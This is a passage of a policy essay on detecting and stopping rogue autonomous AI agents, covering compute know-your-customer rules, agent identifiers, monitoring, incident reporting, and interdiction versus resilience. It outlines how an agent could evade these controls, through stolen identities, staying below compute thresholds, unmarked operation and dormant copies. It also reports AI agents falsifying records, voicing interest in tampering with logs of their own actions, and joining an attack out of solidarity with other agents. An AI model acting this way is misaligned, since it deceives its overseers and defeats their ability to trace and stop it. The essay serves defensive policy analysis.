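An agent that rents computers needs a supplier, which could check its customers' identities. Banks already do this under "know your customer" rules, which began as a way to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.

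*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, as well as those customers' ultimate owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed further duties for the companies, including keeping records and helping with enforcement. Both proposals concern the most advanced AI models, so an agent renting one machine to keep itself running would probably fall below any threshold designed for those models.

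American rules have the same gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A March 2025 copy of the AGORA policy database's entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as not finalized.

A different rule took effect in November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to give companies from China and certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*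 (2026) warns that data centers may have to learn who their customers' customers are, because the rule also covers services sold through intermediaries.

Identifying the customers behind intermediaries could help find an agent that rents computing power through a reseller. But a machine with eight H100s has only about 1 percent of the computing power at which the rule applies, and an agent using the stolen identity of an American company would not appear to come from a listed country. A lower threshold would cover vast numbers of ordinary customers. AISI expected models to get better at passing identity checks.

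Customer checks have an advantage over controls on bomb ingredients because an agent must keep paying for computers, whereas Breivik needed his chemicals only once. If each monthly payment had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the agent, it would have a 46 percent chance of being exposed within a year. An agent running on a hacked computer, or on one whose owner willingly hosts it, would never face these checks.

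### Tracing an agent to its owner

Victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face need to know whose agent is responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each running agent carry an identifier. A separate process would link the agent to a person or company, and the link could stay confidential until an authority needed it. Investigators could then see that one agent had harmed several organizations, or trace helper programs to the agent that created them. Online services could also give agents a separate access channel and close it during an emergency without blocking human users.

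Chan and colleagues acknowledge that thieves could steal identifiers and that an identifier is useful only if other parties recognize it. They add that certificates of good behavior could mislead, citing evidence that websites with a well-known privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

An agent trying to hide might carry no identifier. A missing identifier would be suspicious only if nearly all legitimate agents carried one. If 99 percent of a million legitimate agents did, the other 10,000 would still look just like the agent in hiding. Services would also have to distinguish unmarked agents from human visitors.

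*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents that nobody has registered. The method uses canaries, distinctive pieces of content that the vendor of the agent's model can search for in its records. Canaries based on particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Others, based on meaning, survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task.

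These are real test results, and Hugging Face could have used the method to find out whom to call. But it requires a vendor that keeps records and is willing to search them, so it would not work for an open model on a private computer.

After an attack by an autonomous AI agent, officials would probably want to know quickly who was responsible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need, because it would shape the response to other countries. The exercise doesn't show whether anyone could provide it.

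### Monitoring what agents do and write

A lone attacker's leakage depends on what he says or fails to hide, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning creates a record as it works. However, at least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions.

A model's written reasoning is only partly comparable to leakage. It may leave out things that influence what the model does, and future models may be less open. Agents running on somebody else's hardware may leave no reasoning that a defender can read.

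The base-rate problem that makes it hard to search a population for terrorists is less serious when a company monitors its own agents, because false alarms do less harm. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, and ten of them start attacking other systems. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags one harmless agent in 1,000 will flag nine attackers and about 1,000 harmless agents. The company can pause all of them and restart the harmless ones after a check, whereas police would commit a serious injustice if they detained 1,000 innocent people to stop nine attackers. Pausing an agent does more harm when people depend on it, for example if it helps run a hospital.

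Companies also have to decide how much evidence should trigger a response. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an Institute for Security and Technology report (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), proposes a scale of warning levels. Isolated incidents in products count as Level 2, and a consistent pattern across several products or uses counts as Level 3. The signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

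Like behavioral threat assessment, the scale relies on evidence of change and on several signs appearing together. Both have the weakness that somebody has to judge where a case belongs. For example, the Hugging Face agents falsified some records and did measurable harm, which suggests Level 4, but they did so during a test, while the lower levels mostly concern products.

Developers can also test an agent before releasing it, which nobody can do with a person. The Hugging Face attack shows the risk of relying on this, since the test led to the attack and OpenAI had never intended to release the main model. Tests are useful evidence about an agent only if they can contain it, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends treating containment as a rule that the whole system must enforce at every moment, not as a sealed place.

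### Reporting incidents

Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor agents people run on their own computers. They suggest collecting reports from whoever deals with such agents, including other agents. These reports could partly make up for the lack of monitoring, as tips do for human plotters. But Chan and colleagues worry that agents could flood a reporting system with convincing false reports.

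Relying on agents to report one another looks optimistic for now. METR found that of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognized that it was wrong, but many wanted to help their "peers." A separate model that only monitors the agents might do better.

The replication results are the best argument for detailed incident reports because they suggest that a good report can let other people reproduce the failure, find its cause and test a remedy before the next release. Reporting laws may still miss important cases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

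### Hardening software and institutions

Hardening a target works the same way whether the attacker is one agent, a thousand copies of it or a human hacker. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face stopped the July attack on its own systems without knowing who was responsible. That is good evidence for defending the target, although the attackers had already broken in, and a small company might not have noticed them.

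Software is easier to protect than a city in that one repair can protect every computer that installs it, while a bollard protects only one street. But copies of an agent can look for all the computers that lack the repair. If 50,000 companies use a faulty program and 96 percent fix it within a week, 2,000 are still exposed, and moving from one target to another takes an agent very little effort.

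Institutions can also prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible measures into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying the damage. For cyberterrorism, that could mean detecting intrusions earlier, using AI to find and fix weaknesses, and giving hospitals backup power. To keep institutions from handing too many decisions to AI, the paper suggests requiring human oversight of important ones. These are examples from a framework, and the paper doesn't claim to have tested them.

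### Interdiction or resilience

Interdiction here means finding a harmful agent and cutting it off from what it needs. Resilience means limiting the damage and recovering, whether or not anybody finds the agent.

The strongest argument for interdiction is that an AI agent always depends on machines. Gruetzemacher writes that an AI system operating worldwide would need data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. Defenders could target these without understanding what the system intends. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, which would give defenders an earlier opportunity to intervene. Identifiers and cloud records could help defenders act against one agent without shutting down everyone else's computers.

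Without that precision, interdiction can do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which he accepts could itself be catastrophic. An agent might also survive in dormant copies and start again when power returned.

Bernardi and colleagues make the best case for resilience, arguing that controls on who can develop and use AI will weaken as it gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. One example is a poor basis for a forecast, but even a much slower decline would eventually put dangerous models within reach of more people than governments could supervise.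 Resilience would still help then. Backup power and repaired software are also useful against human attackers, even if no self-sufficient AI agent ever appears.

But there is little evidence that resilience works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure a society's resilience, which would at least show where it is weak. Gruetzemacher says resilience work is politically tractable and can begin immediately, but experience with hardening against terrorism suggests it can be slow. More than nine years after the Manchester bombing, the main duties of Martyn's Law had not taken effect.

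The two approaches also support each other. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to cut off a network or a data center if they know that hospitals and food supplies can cope without it. Where an agent runs should decide which approach comes first. A developer or cloud company can stop an agent on its own machines within minutes, so interdiction is the easier choice there. If the agent runs an open model on a private computer, its victims may have to rely on their own defenses until somebody finds the machine.
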